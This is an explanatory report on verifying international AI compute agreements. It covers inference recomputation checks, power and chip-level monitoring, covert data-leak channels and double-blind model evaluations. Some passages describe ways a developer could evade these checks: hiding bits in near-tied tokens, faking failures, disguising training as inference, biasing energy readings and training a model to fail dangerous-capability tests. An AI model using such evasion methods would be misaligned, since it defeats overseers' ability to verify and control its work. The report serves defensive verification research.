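Karvonen and colleagues measure how far a recorded answer departs from the rerun, instead of demanding an exact match. A model gives each possible token i a score ℓ_i. The software adds random noise g_i, multiplied by a setting T called the temperature, and picks the token with the highest total:

z_i = ℓ_i + T × g_i

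The noise comes from a starting number called a seed. If the developer discloses the seed, the verifier can add exactly the same noise, and the totals can then differ only because the model's scores differ. For each token, the verifier computes a gap:

gap = z(token the rerun would pick) − z(token in the record)

The gap is zero when the tokens match, which happened more than 98% of the time in honest runs. If rounding changed which of two nearly tied tokens was chosen, the gap is small. Large gaps are more common if the developer used another model. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens before deciding. It feeds the finished text through the model in one pass instead of generating the answer again, which typically makes the processing three to five times faster.

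The team tested this on three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. They generated about a million tokens on each of several set-ups, some correct and some deliberately wrong. They scored the method by the area under the curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, with false alarms limited to 1% of honest batches. The method scored above 0.999 within 300 tokens at detecting a model whose weights had been compressed to 4 bits each, a common way to save memory. Compressing the model's working memory to 8 bits was a subtler change and typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

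The method did worst with the largest model when the team accepted several types of chip as legitimate. In that case, it couldn't reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0. Its performance recovered when the verifier used the same chips and software as the developer, and other ways of combining the gaps also helped. The models were small by current standards. The experiments tested whether an answer came from the declared set-up, not whether an expert could disguise a training job as inference.

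A second version of the method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed samples of the model's internal calculations and detected the 4-bit model from just two tokens. But the developer has to save these samples while the model is running, and they don't show that the model chose the tokens. A cheating developer could write any text, run it through the declared model and save genuine samples.

Developers may be able to make exact reruns possible by keeping better records. Cankaya and colleagues note that inference is already repeatable to the last bit on many systems if the hardware, software and number of simultaneous requests stay the same. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has published software that makes inference repeatable in this way for a large commercial model, reportedly with little loss of speed. To rerun the work, the verifier would need either the same chips or an accurate simulation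 of them. In *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, Cankaya admits that using the prover's own technology to catch the prover's lies "seems fallible", and suggests isolating a clone of the prover's system and adding a rougher check on a machine that the verifier controls.

### False alarms and the price of being caught

If the government checks 3,000 answers a month one at a time, a 1% false alarm rate would produce about 30 false alarms even if the developer were entirely honest. If 0.1% of the records were bad and every check on them worked, there would also be three real alarms. A stricter threshold of one false alarm in 10,000 would bring the expected number of false alarms below one, but the government would miss more of the subtle breaches. It could also pool many answers before judging them, which would work better for detecting a developer that used the wrong model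 all month than one that did so for an hour.

Cankaya worries that the agreement will collapse if the verifier treats every fault that raises an alarm as a breach, and that the checks will become ineffective if the prover can blame every breach on a fault. The parties would need to test the system first to learn what its ordinary errors look like. They would also need to agree beforehand on follow-up steps that end in a finding of either malfunction or cheating. Cankaya doesn't specify those steps, and they may be harder to negotiate than the equipment.

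The case for sampling rests on a model of the cheat that the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell call a *covert adversary*. This is a party that will cheat if it expects to get away with it but badly wants to avoid exposure. Checks deter such a party when:

chance of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

To deter cheating that has a 95% chance of being detected, the loss from being caught has to be only slightly larger than the gain from cheating. At 26%, the figure for the weaker checks in the table, it has to be almost four times as large. With monthly audits, a developer that cheated all year would have a 97% chance of being caught at least once, even if each audit had only a 26% chance of detecting it. But a single training run that finished in five weeks might face only one or two audits.

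Governments can increase the penalties for a company through fines, lost contracts or a ban on using the model. But a state that expects a secret lead in AI to be decisive may not fear any available penalty, and a party that has decided to leave the agreement has no reason to hide. The covert-adversary condition also requires convincing evidence of cheating. If the prover can plausibly blame a faulty chip, being caught harms it much less.

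### Proofs instead of reruns

A *zero-knowledge proof* could remove the need for a sealed facility. It lets the developer prove to the government that a calculation gave a stated result without revealing private inputs such as the weights. The developer has to do extra work to produce the proof, but no government device handles the private inputs in readable form.

That extra work is very large. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 system that took 2,646 seconds to prove a single token from a model with 7 billion parameters. Another system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, plus 986 seconds to prepare the commitments. At one pass per token, a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days to prove, plus 23 days to prepare the commitments.

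Proving only a sample of answers would reduce the overhead. An auditor can check a finished answer in one pass, as DiFR does, so one proof per sampled answer might be enough. At 803 seconds each, 3,000 proofs would take one chip 28 days, not counting preparation. For a model with a trillion parameters, the same sample would occupy about 70 chips for a month, or 1.4% of the May cluster, assuming the computation grew in proportion to model size. Nobody has shown that these systems work at that size, but the overhead looks much more manageable for a monthly audit than for every answer.

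Cankaya's second plan is to adopt zero-knowledge proofs if they mature. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that researchers have brought these proofs closer to practical use over the past two years, and that proving frontier models' answers in real time is increasingly plausible in the coming years. A proof that the declared model wrote an answer would still not show whether the customer had used it for prohibited research. To show that, the developer would also have to run the inspection software inside a proof, which would take more computation.

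### What could still get out

A verifier that tolerates small mismatches may accept either of two nearly tied tokens, and the developer can use the choice between them to send hidden messages. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this leaks about 0.1 bits per token even with DiFR-style checks. For 200,000 chips running at full capacity, that amounts to 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a 1,000-gigabyte model in under three days. The researchers consider this by far the largest remaining leak, and exact reruns would close it.

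At the same rate, the May cluster would need about three months to leak the whole model. But a set of adjustments to an existing model might take up only one gigabyte, which the cluster could leak in a little over two hours. These are worst cases, in which the cheat controls every answer the cluster sends.

A much slower leak might be enough to pass on research results. The developer could pretend that a machine had failed partway through an answer and encode information in the point where the answer broke off. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could carry about 1,000 bits a day from a cluster of 200,000 chips without raising the failure rate above normal. That is far too little to move a model, but an experiment's most valuable result is sometimes a single fact. Reporting which of eight training methods worked best, for example, takes only three bits. An agreement on automated AI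 research therefore has to combine the edge taps with checks on how the chips' time is used.

The gateway also does not restrict incoming information, since customers can write whatever they like in a request. It protects only the cables, so guards and sensors would have to make sure that the cluster had no other way to communicate, such as radio signals or fluctuations on the power line.

### Storage, cost and installation

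The developer has to keep its plain traffic for as long as the government may ask about it. For a cluster of 100,000 chips, Cankaya and colleagues estimate up to 1,260 petabytes of traffic a year (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Hard drives for that much data would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. The government would store up to 200 petabytes of hashes. Both storage estimates assume that every token is sent in its own packet and every packet has its own hash. This is very wasteful, so a real system could need far less storage.

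Hashing packets in larger groups saves space and protects customers' privacy. Unlike the developer's own commitments, the tap's hashes don't include a random number to prevent guessing. If a hash covered only one token in a predictable format, the government could hash all 200,000 or so tokens in the model's vocabulary beforehand and look up which one was sent. Covering 100 packets with each hash makes such guessing infeasible, but the auditors then have to rerun more work for every hash they pick.

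Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that taps at the edge of a data centre would add less than 0.01% to its cost. Much of the technology is already on sale, and the German stock exchange uses similar devices to monitor trading. Taps on the internal cables would give much better evidence about training, but would add roughly 0.2–1.5%. Those cables carry so much data that the taps would probably have to sample it.

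Installing internal taps is also harder. Splitters work on optical fibre, but the shortest links, inside a rack of chips, usually run over copper. Copying signals from copper would require new electronics from the companies that make the switches or signal boosters, and manufacturing couldn't start for at least a year. Splitting a beam also weakens it, and engineers don't yet know whether every fibre link could tolerate the loss. Cankaya recommends starting with a pilot that covers only inference.

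Amodo is building one, which combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. A rack is large enough to test whether the taps, records and reruns work together, but it can't reproduce the internal traffic of a training run spread over thousands of chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site with H100 servers. A government-funded red team, a group of experts who try to defeat the equipment, controls the test plan there and publishes the failures as well as the successes.

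*The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* proposes bringing Britain's AI Security Institute into Amodo's pilot. Its author, Tom Milton, runs Amodo and acknowledges that the company stands to gain. The institute would review the design and could then try to pass off training as inference. The sampling calculation depends on d, the chance that a check exposes a disguised job, and the institute's success rate would give the first real estimate of it.

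## Chips, power meters and secure processors as sources of evidence

Taps at the edge of a cluster record what enters and leaves it, but not what the chips do in between. The chips can provide some of that information by reporting what software they have loaded, and meters on the power supply can provide some too. The developer owns the chips and chooses what they run, so the government has to know how far the developer could distort each kind of evidence.

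### Signed reports from the chip

*Attestation* is a signed statement by a chip about which hardware, software or model is running on it. Suppose the government wants to confirm that the servers in the May cluster loaded the inference program the developer had declared:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key inside each chip. It also signs a certificate confirming that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip.
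2. When the server starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software it loads. Engineers call this hash the measurement, and it can also cover the model's weights.
3. The government sends the chip a random number. The chip puts the number and the measurement into a report and signs it with the secret key. The random number stops the developer from sending an old report.
4. The government checks the signature, then checks the certificate against the manufacturer's own public key. Finally, it compares the measurement with the hash of the program it expected.

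If everything matches, a genuine chip loaded the declared program. But the measurement covers only the software at launch, so a program that can both train and serve models gives the same measurement whichever it does later. The government would need to approve a program that could only do inference and couldn't load more code later. Baker and colleagues list a broader version of this problem as unsolved: how to check what code a chip is running, and where it keeps the model and data, when the developer may be trying to hide both.

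### What confidential computing protects

A signed report would be of little use if the developer could change the program a minute later. *Confidential computing* is meant to prevent this by running the program in a protected part of the machine. The hardware detects tampering and encrypts the program's memory with keys that the machine's operator never has. The same protection can also hide a model from the people testing it.

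Newer chips protect more data. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Nvidia's H100 chips encrypt data travelling to and from the server's main processor, but not the data in their own memory or on the direct links between chips. The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts all of these. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) assumed the protections were secure and measured only how much they slowed a server with eight Blackwell chips. Well-configured inference ran 1–3% slower and training 10–13% slower, although standard inference software ran 30–40% slower until they adjusted it.

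They also tested only one server, whose eight chips have about 1,460 gigabytes of usable memory in total. The largest models take up several thousand gigabytes, so they must be spread over several servers. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that current versions of confidential computing are typically impractical for models of that size.

This security depends entirely on the manufacturer. Anyone who obtained its signing keys could certify a fake chip, and a hidden design flaw could make a genuine chip sign false reports. Independent scrutiny of Nvidia's system is fairly recent. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) set out to explain how the system works so that other researchers could study its security.

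The workshop report adds that confidential computing typically offers limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. This limitation matters more for verification than for ordinary business use. A bank that rents a protected server mainly worries about the cloud company's software and staff, whereas a developer under inspection may own the building and have months of unsupervised access to the machine. Tamper-evident enclosures would help. Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough to start with, including for commercial models, but notes that its designers did not build it to resist great powers. Governments in an agreement between rival states would therefore want some evidence that doesn't come from the chips.

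### Recognising training from its use of electricity

In each training step, the chips process some data, work out how the model should change, and update its weights. Inference involves only the first of these. The update moves a lot of numbers but does little arithmetic, so the chips' power use briefly drops.

Nvidia chips have built-in counters for power, temperature and other physical readings. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) trained software to detect AI training from nine of these readings, taken once a second. The software was 98.2% accurate over 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, but only 43–87% accurate on the disguised jobs that were hardest to classify. The method also depends on the readings being genuine. A cloud company can read the counters on chips it rents out, but a developer that owns its chips controls the software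 that reads them, and could invent readings or replay old ones.

The government could use its own instrument instead. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, their software distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on. They also disguised training in four ways, which slowed it by 28–69%. The software detected training under three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, even when it had learned from no examples of that disguise. It detected training under the fourth between 48% and 88% of the time, depending on the model, and at least 98% of the time once they added a rule that checked for the drop in power during an update.

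*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a method for checking that a GPU runs only declared jobs. The verifier records the electrical signature of each declared kind of work, and software flags anything that doesn't match these signatures, so the method needs no examples of cheating. On one H200 GPU, it detected all 188 periods of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds.

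It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all but half an hour of that time. With a probe on each of the May cluster's 5,000 chips, the same rate would produce nearly 570 false alarms an hour, so the government would have to pool readings from many chips, which Kimpson didn't test. The model was also tiny, with 168 million parameters.

A developer could also interfere with the reference recordings, because the government has to make them on the developer's chips. When training made up about 5% of the recordings used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed all of the best-hidden training and still raised no alarms on declared work. A lack of alarms therefore doesn't prove compliance. The government would have to supervise the recordings and later test the monitor by running hidden training itself. Testing it with unhidden training wouldn't be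 enough, because the compromised monitor still detected that kind.

One meter for the whole building would be much easier to install. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents software that tracks this rhythm even as its speed changes. In simulations, the software detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of power readings taken just twice a second.

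The software gave a false alarm in 1% of five-minute windows, which would mean about 90 a month, so the researchers judged each day's windows together. This cut false alarms to about one day in a thousand. The most effective disguise varied the amount of work in each training step. It hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute windows, but the software still caught 87% of those runs within a day. In a small experiment, the disguise also required 93% more computing to train an equally good model.

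These results need confirming at a real data centre, since the team simulated all the building's power readings and had to devise its own model of inference. A large enough battery could smooth out the rhythm, though the government could put a second meter between the battery and the chips. The software also detects permitted training and other machinery with a similar rhythm, so an alarm would be a reason to check the job list more closely but would not show that the developer had cheated.

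### How much computation a power reading could miss

To enforce a compute limit, a government must know how much training took place. In principle, it could estimate this by dividing the energy a cluster used by the energy needed for each operation, but manufacturers' figures are too rough for this. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites tests in which H100 servers rated at 10.2 kilowatts peaked at 8.4. A government that divided a busy site's power by the rated figure would undercount the servers running there by about 18%.

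Suppose better calibration lets the government estimate total computation to within 10%, and the developer declares the training run from the earlier example, 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The readings would be consistent with anything from 1.08 × 10^26 to 1.32 × 10^26 operations, so 1.2 × 10^25 undeclared operations could go unnoticed. That is slightly more than Anthropic's proposed threshold for an entire training run.

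The seriousness of this gap depends on where the error comes from. Random errors are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so they mostly cancel out over many readings. If each reading is independent, the error in the total falls with the square root of their number. The run lasts 35 days, or 840 hours, so hourly readings that were each off by about 10% would give:

10% ÷ √840 ≈ 0.35%

That leaves only about 4 × 10^23 operations uncertain. A *bias* pushes every reading in the same direction, so taking more readings doesn't reduce it. If the meter always reads low, the government can find the bias by comparing the meter with a better one. A bias that the developer can adjust is much harder to correct for.

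Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, identify such a bias in the energy used per operation. A meter shows only the total:

energy = energy per operation × operations + overhead

Nvidia's A100 used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation in a common 16-bit number format, depending mostly on the numbers it was multiplying. A developer could choose declared work that used little energy. The government would have to allow for it using a lot, so the developer could use the difference for hidden work.

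The researchers calculated the most hidden work that even a perfect meter could miss, as a share of everything the chip could do in the declared format over the same period. In the worst case, declared work takes up 42% of the chip's capacity:

0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 + 0.26 ≈ 1.16

The 0.51 is the energy in picojoules of the lowest-energy hidden operation the team measured, and the 0.26 comes from uncertainty about overhead. The answer can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a simpler number format, which the chip processes faster. This calculation assumes that every uncertainty favours the cheat at once. In a test, the team hid work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity while using no more energy than an honest run could have.

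Other evidence can narrow the range. If the government reruns the declared work, measures its energy use and knows the chip's clock speed, the worst case falls to 0.34. Without the clock speed it stays at about 1, and nobody has a deployable way to check clock speed in an opponent's data centre. If the hidden work has to resemble the AI calculations the team measured, and can't just multiply zeros, the figure falls to 0.071. A tighter estimate of the overhead brings it to 0.059.

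Kimpson and colleagues measured individual chips and do not extend their results to whole clusters, but applying the results to the May cluster gives a rough guide. Its theoretical capacity for the month was about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, so a share of 0.41 would be about 5.5 × 10^24 hidden operations, and a share of 0.059 would be about 8 × 10^23. Power readings alone are therefore a poor way to count operations. They are more useful for checking a job list that the government has already tested by other means, such as recomputation.

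### Linking the readings to a place

A meter covers only the chips connected to it, so the government must also know that the chips on the job list are still in the building. Timed signals can help. A chip that replies within two milliseconds can be at most 300 kilometres away, because the developer can delay the reply but can't make it travel faster than light.

Suppose the job list shows that 512 chips served customers on 12 May. The government would expect those chips to answer from the right region and attest to the declared software, and their metered power use to be typical of inference. The developer would have to explain any chips that drew power while listed as idle or answered from too far away. Inspectors would still have to check the serial numbers, because response times give only a general location.

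### Lucid Computing's European testbed

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a project to combine several of these checks and then have experts try to defeat them. The host is an unnamed, government-funded research institute that runs computing clusters for domestic users. Lucid is adding its equipment to two servers, each with eight H100 chips, and will test it while the servers run real jobs. The project covers claims about where the chips are, how they are used, and which model they have loaded.

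An added management board starts before the rest of the server. It checks the firmware, signs the power readings, and gives the server a fixed identity that inspectors can use to audit its location. The processors attest to the software and the model. A programmable network card and a traffic-limiting device restrict the data going in and out, and record measurements of the traffic without copying it in full.

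A computer inside the cluster, called the Assurance Node, compares this evidence with a signed *job manifest* that lists the declared work. It then applies the agreed rules and issues a signed receipt. Hashes link the receipts into a chain, so altering an old one would break the links that follow it.

Lucid has set four targets:

- Estimates of computation based on power should be within 10% of H100 benchmarks.
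- The system should detect any unauthorised change in the chips' location.
- It should detect network traffic above the approved limits.
- Lucid should fix every high or critical vulnerability found during the test cycle.

The host institute controls the red team and writes the test plan, which Lucid cannot review in advance. Lucid builds the equipment and repairs any faults. The red team will try to forge attestations, falsify power readings, hide network traffic and tamper with the hardware. The parties are to agree on publication rules before testing begins, and they will publish the results even if the system fails. Lucid therefore has little control over how difficult the tests are or whether anyone hears about a failure, which is important because it develops verification products.

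The targets are less demanding than the red-teaming plan. An estimate could be within 10% on benchmarks but off by much more if a developer deliberately ran workloads that used little energy, so the red team should test unusual workloads as well as false readings. Lucid would meet the vulnerability target if the red team found nothing, so how demanding that target is depends on how hard the team looks. Using H100s also makes physical security more important, because they don't encrypt their memory or the links between chips.

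The project is due to last 18 months, and Lucid does not appear to have published any test results by early December 2026. At the end of the project, Lucid plans to release an open-source design, standard formats for manifests and receipts, installation instructions, and the red team's methods and findings. It also intends to build a prototype for recomputation. A progress review by Amodo, which Lucid cites, rated the recomputation algorithms well advanced but found server security, tap installation and physical inspections all behind schedule.

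Lucid says that "this is not a treaty-grade verification stack". The system covers sixteen chips, far fewer than a frontier cluster, and nobody has worked out how to extend it to 100,000. Lucid expects the hardest parts to be handling the number of devices on the network cables and proving that each is properly installed. The equipment provides no evidence about undeclared computers, and it can limit and measure unintended leaks of information but not eliminate them.

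### New chips or added devices

Chipmakers could build stronger checks into future chips. Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, propose adding a "guarantee processor" to the AI chip's data path. It could add up the computation in a training run and report only whether the total was under a limit, or stop a run that exceeded it. An enclosure around the chip would detect tampering, erase any secrets and disable the chip. They estimate a mature prototype would take three years and cost about $30 million, after which chipmakers would have to turn it into a product.

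| | Security features in current chips | New chips with a guarantee processor | Devices added to existing servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Available now | Three years to a prototype, then product development and replacement of older chips | 18 months planned for Lucid's 16-chip trial; longer for a large cluster |
| Cost | 1–3% of inference speed and 10–13% of training speed on one Blackwell server | About $30 million for the prototype; manufacturing and replacement are extra | Low for a building-wide power meter; unknown for devices on thousands of servers |
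| What the verifier must trust | The manufacturer, its keys and the chip's physical protection | The published design, and that the factory followed it | The device, its installation and its physical protection |

Added devices can be deployed sooner than built-in features, because the millions of AI chips already in use won't gain a guarantee processor. Baker and colleagues think built-in features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, since they monitor a chip's work most directly.

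The chip and the current probe are harder to compare on trust. Ammann and Dalrymple want an open chip design that independent experts can examine. A government would still have to confirm that the finished chip matched the design, and Baker and colleagues list comparing a scanned chip with its design as an open research problem. A current probe is far simpler to inspect, and the government can supply its own. But somebody has to install it and make sure nobody moves it. Gargiulo and Kulp expect this to require access to the hardware and probably a continuous presence on site.

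Some researchers hope to avoid adding any hardware to servers. At the AViD workshop, Mauricio Baker of RAND proposed having chips respond to queries about the contents of their memory, or prove that they had erased it. This might show that a chip had no room for an undeclared model. For now, a developer and its own government could start with the security features already in the developer's chips and a power meter on the building, if both were willing to trust the chips' manufacturer.

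## Testing models when the developer and the government both hold secrets

Power meters and signed reports from chips don't show what a model can do. If an agreement allowed only tested models to do automated research, someone would have to run the tests, which is awkward when the developer and the government each have secrets to keep from the other.

The developer won't hand over the model's weights, and the government has two reasons to keep its questions secret. First, questions that test whether a model could help someone build a weapon may contain knowledge about weapons. Second, a developer that saw the questions could train on them, by accident or on purpose. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models. Leaks tend to raise scores, but on a test of dangerous abilities a developer might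 prefer a low score and could train its model to fail those questions.

Usually one side has had to reveal its secrets to the other. When evaluators send questions through a developer's ordinary interface, the developer's computers receive them in readable form, and evaluators can't easily check a promise not to keep them. Evaluators who had the model's weights could run the tests on their own machines. But Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a readable copy of a frontier model's weights so that a test could stay secret.

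The developer and the government can also put both secrets in an *enclave*, the protected part of a machine that confidential computing relies on. The developer sends in the weights, the government sends in the questions, and only the agreed results come out.

### A rehearsal with a public model

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for working with data its users can't see, tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and the British institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the pilot in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. Both sides used public substitutes for their secrets. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old OpenAI model, in place of one of its own, and the institute supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a biology dataset, in place of a confidential test.

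Each organisation kept its material on its own servers, which ran OpenMined's PySyft software. The enclave was on a machine in Microsoft's cloud, with an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100. The test then went as follows:

1. Each organisation offered a mock version of its material, with the same format as the original but invented contents.
2. A researcher used the mock versions to write the test code and submitted it for review. Rules attached to the code set out which inputs it could use, how it would run and who would receive the result.
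3. Staff at both organisations read the code and the rules. They could also check the enclave's signed report to see which software it was running. Both organisations then signed their approval.
4. The servers sent the model and the questions to the enclave over encrypted connections.
5. The enclave ran the model on the questions and sent the result to the researcher who had started the test. It then deleted what was left and shut down.

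Writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent the rest, about 96% of the time, writing and approving the test. This test was unusually easy to approve because it had five questions and a model with no secrets. A real one might have thousands of questions and code that the developer didn't want anyone to read.

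The researcher could see GPT-2's whole design, so the pilot didn't show how a developer could hide a model's design from its testers. Trask and colleagues also warned that in a larger cluster, the timing of messages between chips might reveal something about the model. The participants found the amount of technical detail hard to follow and wanted something like the padlock browsers show for a secure website. OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the pilot missed the main goal, which was for two organisations to protect material that was actually confidential.

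### Real weights and unseen questions

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced two double-blind tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model whose weights Google keeps secret. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) present the tests as a way to stop questions leaking into training. They expect the method to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies.

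The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an independent evaluator, ran the first test. The questions came from a reserve held by MLCommons, an industry body that produces AI benchmarks, and no model had processed them before. They covered chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran the other test, using its own questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore. The evaluators did not see the weights, and Google did not see the questions or the answers.

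The code was harder to deal with than the data. In 2024 both sides could read everything that would run in the enclave, but the software that runs Gemini contains trade secrets. An evaluator who can't read it can't tell whether it copies the questions somewhere. Trask and colleagues propose letting the developer black out parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts call only functions from an agreed list. The list would include operations such as adding two blocks of numbers, and leave out anything that could send data over a network. The evaluator could then be fairly confident that the hidden code wasn't leaking the questions, without knowing what it did. An evaluator could hide its scoring method from the developer in the same way.

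The method requires code built from open-source functions. Google met this requirement only in part, because replacing all of its own versions would have taken too much engineering. AVERI went ahead knowing that some code would remain unchecked. Google's services also signed and verified the enclave's report, and outsiders couldn't rebuild every part of the system software to confirm that it matched the published source.

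In these tests, Google owned both the computer and the model. H100s don't encrypt their own memory, so AVERI's questions were unencrypted inside a chip in a Google data centre. Reading them would have required a physical attack, which Google was unlikely to attempt for benchmark questions. A government with questions about nuclear weapons would probably want the machine somewhere else. The design allows this, because the enclave's host gets no special power except to switch it off. But if the government hosted it, the developer would have to worry about physical attacks on its weights.

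Larger models would also need a larger enclave. The pilot used a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so it would need at least 13 such chips, more than one standard server holds. The links between H100s are also unencrypted, so a test of that size would probably require newer chips or better physical protection. Trask and colleagues list running the system on many servers as their next step.

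Their report contains no test scores, which is reasonable because the trial was meant to test secrecy. But Google couldn't have disputed a bad score by pointing to an unfair question, because it wasn't allowed to see the questions. If a low score could stop a developer from using a model, the developer would want a way to appeal. For example, a third party with access to both the questions and the answers might regrade a sample, or both sides might approve the grading software beforehand.

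Tests of AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, need even more information. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher quoted in Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, gives the example of an agent that books the right flight but makes a serious mistake along the way. Evaluators would miss the mistake if the enclave released only a final score. They would need to see each step or have software inside the enclave examine the steps, and the developer would have to review every extra output before agreeing.

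### Negotiated access in the United States

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models under agreements it negotiates with each developer. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in 2024, when the centre was still called the US AI Safety Institute. Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST.

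Developers often give the centre versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. Testers learn little about what a model knows if it refuses to answer, and someone may later find a way round the refusal. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, which is a simpler way to protect both sides' secrets than an enclave, as long as the developer is willing to make its model available there. The government can keep its questions on its own systems, while the developer relies on the agreement and the government's security to protect the model.

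Others could write some of the centre's questions. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes TRAINS, a group formed in November 2024 to test AI models for national security risks. Its first members came from the Department of Defense, including the National Security Agency (NSA), the Department of Energy and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. More than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026. They develop tests together and run joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises. A verification project would need a similar mix of people, although TRAINS was set up to study models rather than data centres.

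Technical staff at AI developers and government institutes can work closely together. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports daily contact with both institutes during critical phases of the work. Google DeepMind has agreed to share models, data and ideas with the UK AI Security Institute (Google DeepMind, 2025). The institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* explains that its specialists look for weaknesses in developers' safeguards and help fix them. The developers take part voluntarily in all these cases.

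The American arrangements have become more secretive since May. The White House's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, called for a classified process to measure models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence.

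While the White House was still completing the order, officials told the centre to take down the announcement of the May agreements. After President Trump signed it, they told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while the government put the order into effect. The centre kept testing models internally, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The government finished the voluntary testing framework in August but planned to show it only to participating companies, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports. It had still not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

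The centre's director, Chris Fall, left after three months, as SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months* reports. The centre now has an acting head and a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to the Associated Press, officials recently asked its staff to report informally to the White House, leading some critics to question the centre's independence.

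This secrecy may protect the tests, but it makes the results less useful in an international agreement. Another government can't give much weight to an evaluation if it sees neither the method nor the score. It could run its own tests, but even an ally may have to wait. In September the White House wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the UK AI Security Institute tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

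### Tools that both sides helped to build

In most of these cases a developer supplied a model and a government supplied tests. Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the US nuclear stockpile, went further and together built a *classifier*, software that sorts text into categories, to separate worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. The NNSA drew up a list of warning signs that it could share with Anthropic's engineers, who used it to build the classifier. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that the classifier had been about 96% accurate in preliminary tests and that the company was already using it on conversations with its model, Claude.

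The two sides could divide the work because a warning sign is much less sensitive than the weapons knowledge behind it. Designers of a verification tool could look for similar substitutes for secret information. A government might tell a developer which kinds of tampering a sensor must withstand without revealing how its intelligence agencies learned of them. However, the classifier is a safeguard that Anthropic operates. Its accuracy in a test is no evidence that the company has it switched on, or that it works as well on millions of real conversations, nearly all of which are harmless.

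The British institute has made its evaluation software, Inspect, open source. Developers can read the code, run it on their own models and propose changes, while the institute keeps its most sensitive questions secret. Shared software could also shorten the approval stage, which took up most of the 2024 pilot, because reviewers who already knew Inspect would need to read only the parts specific to a new test. Trask and colleagues mention Inspect among the evaluation tools that people could use with their system.

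American officials at CAISSI also worked with the data firm Scale AI to develop DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve either good or harmful purposes. About 30 frontier models answered roughly half of the questions correctly, and the best managed about 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale AI kept the questions private so that models couldn't learn them in advance. But if it tested the models through their ordinary interfaces, the developers' computers have received all 600. Testing in an enclave would avoid this, and NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations that use PySyft to protect both developers and the owners of the test data.

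### From a test score to a kept agreement

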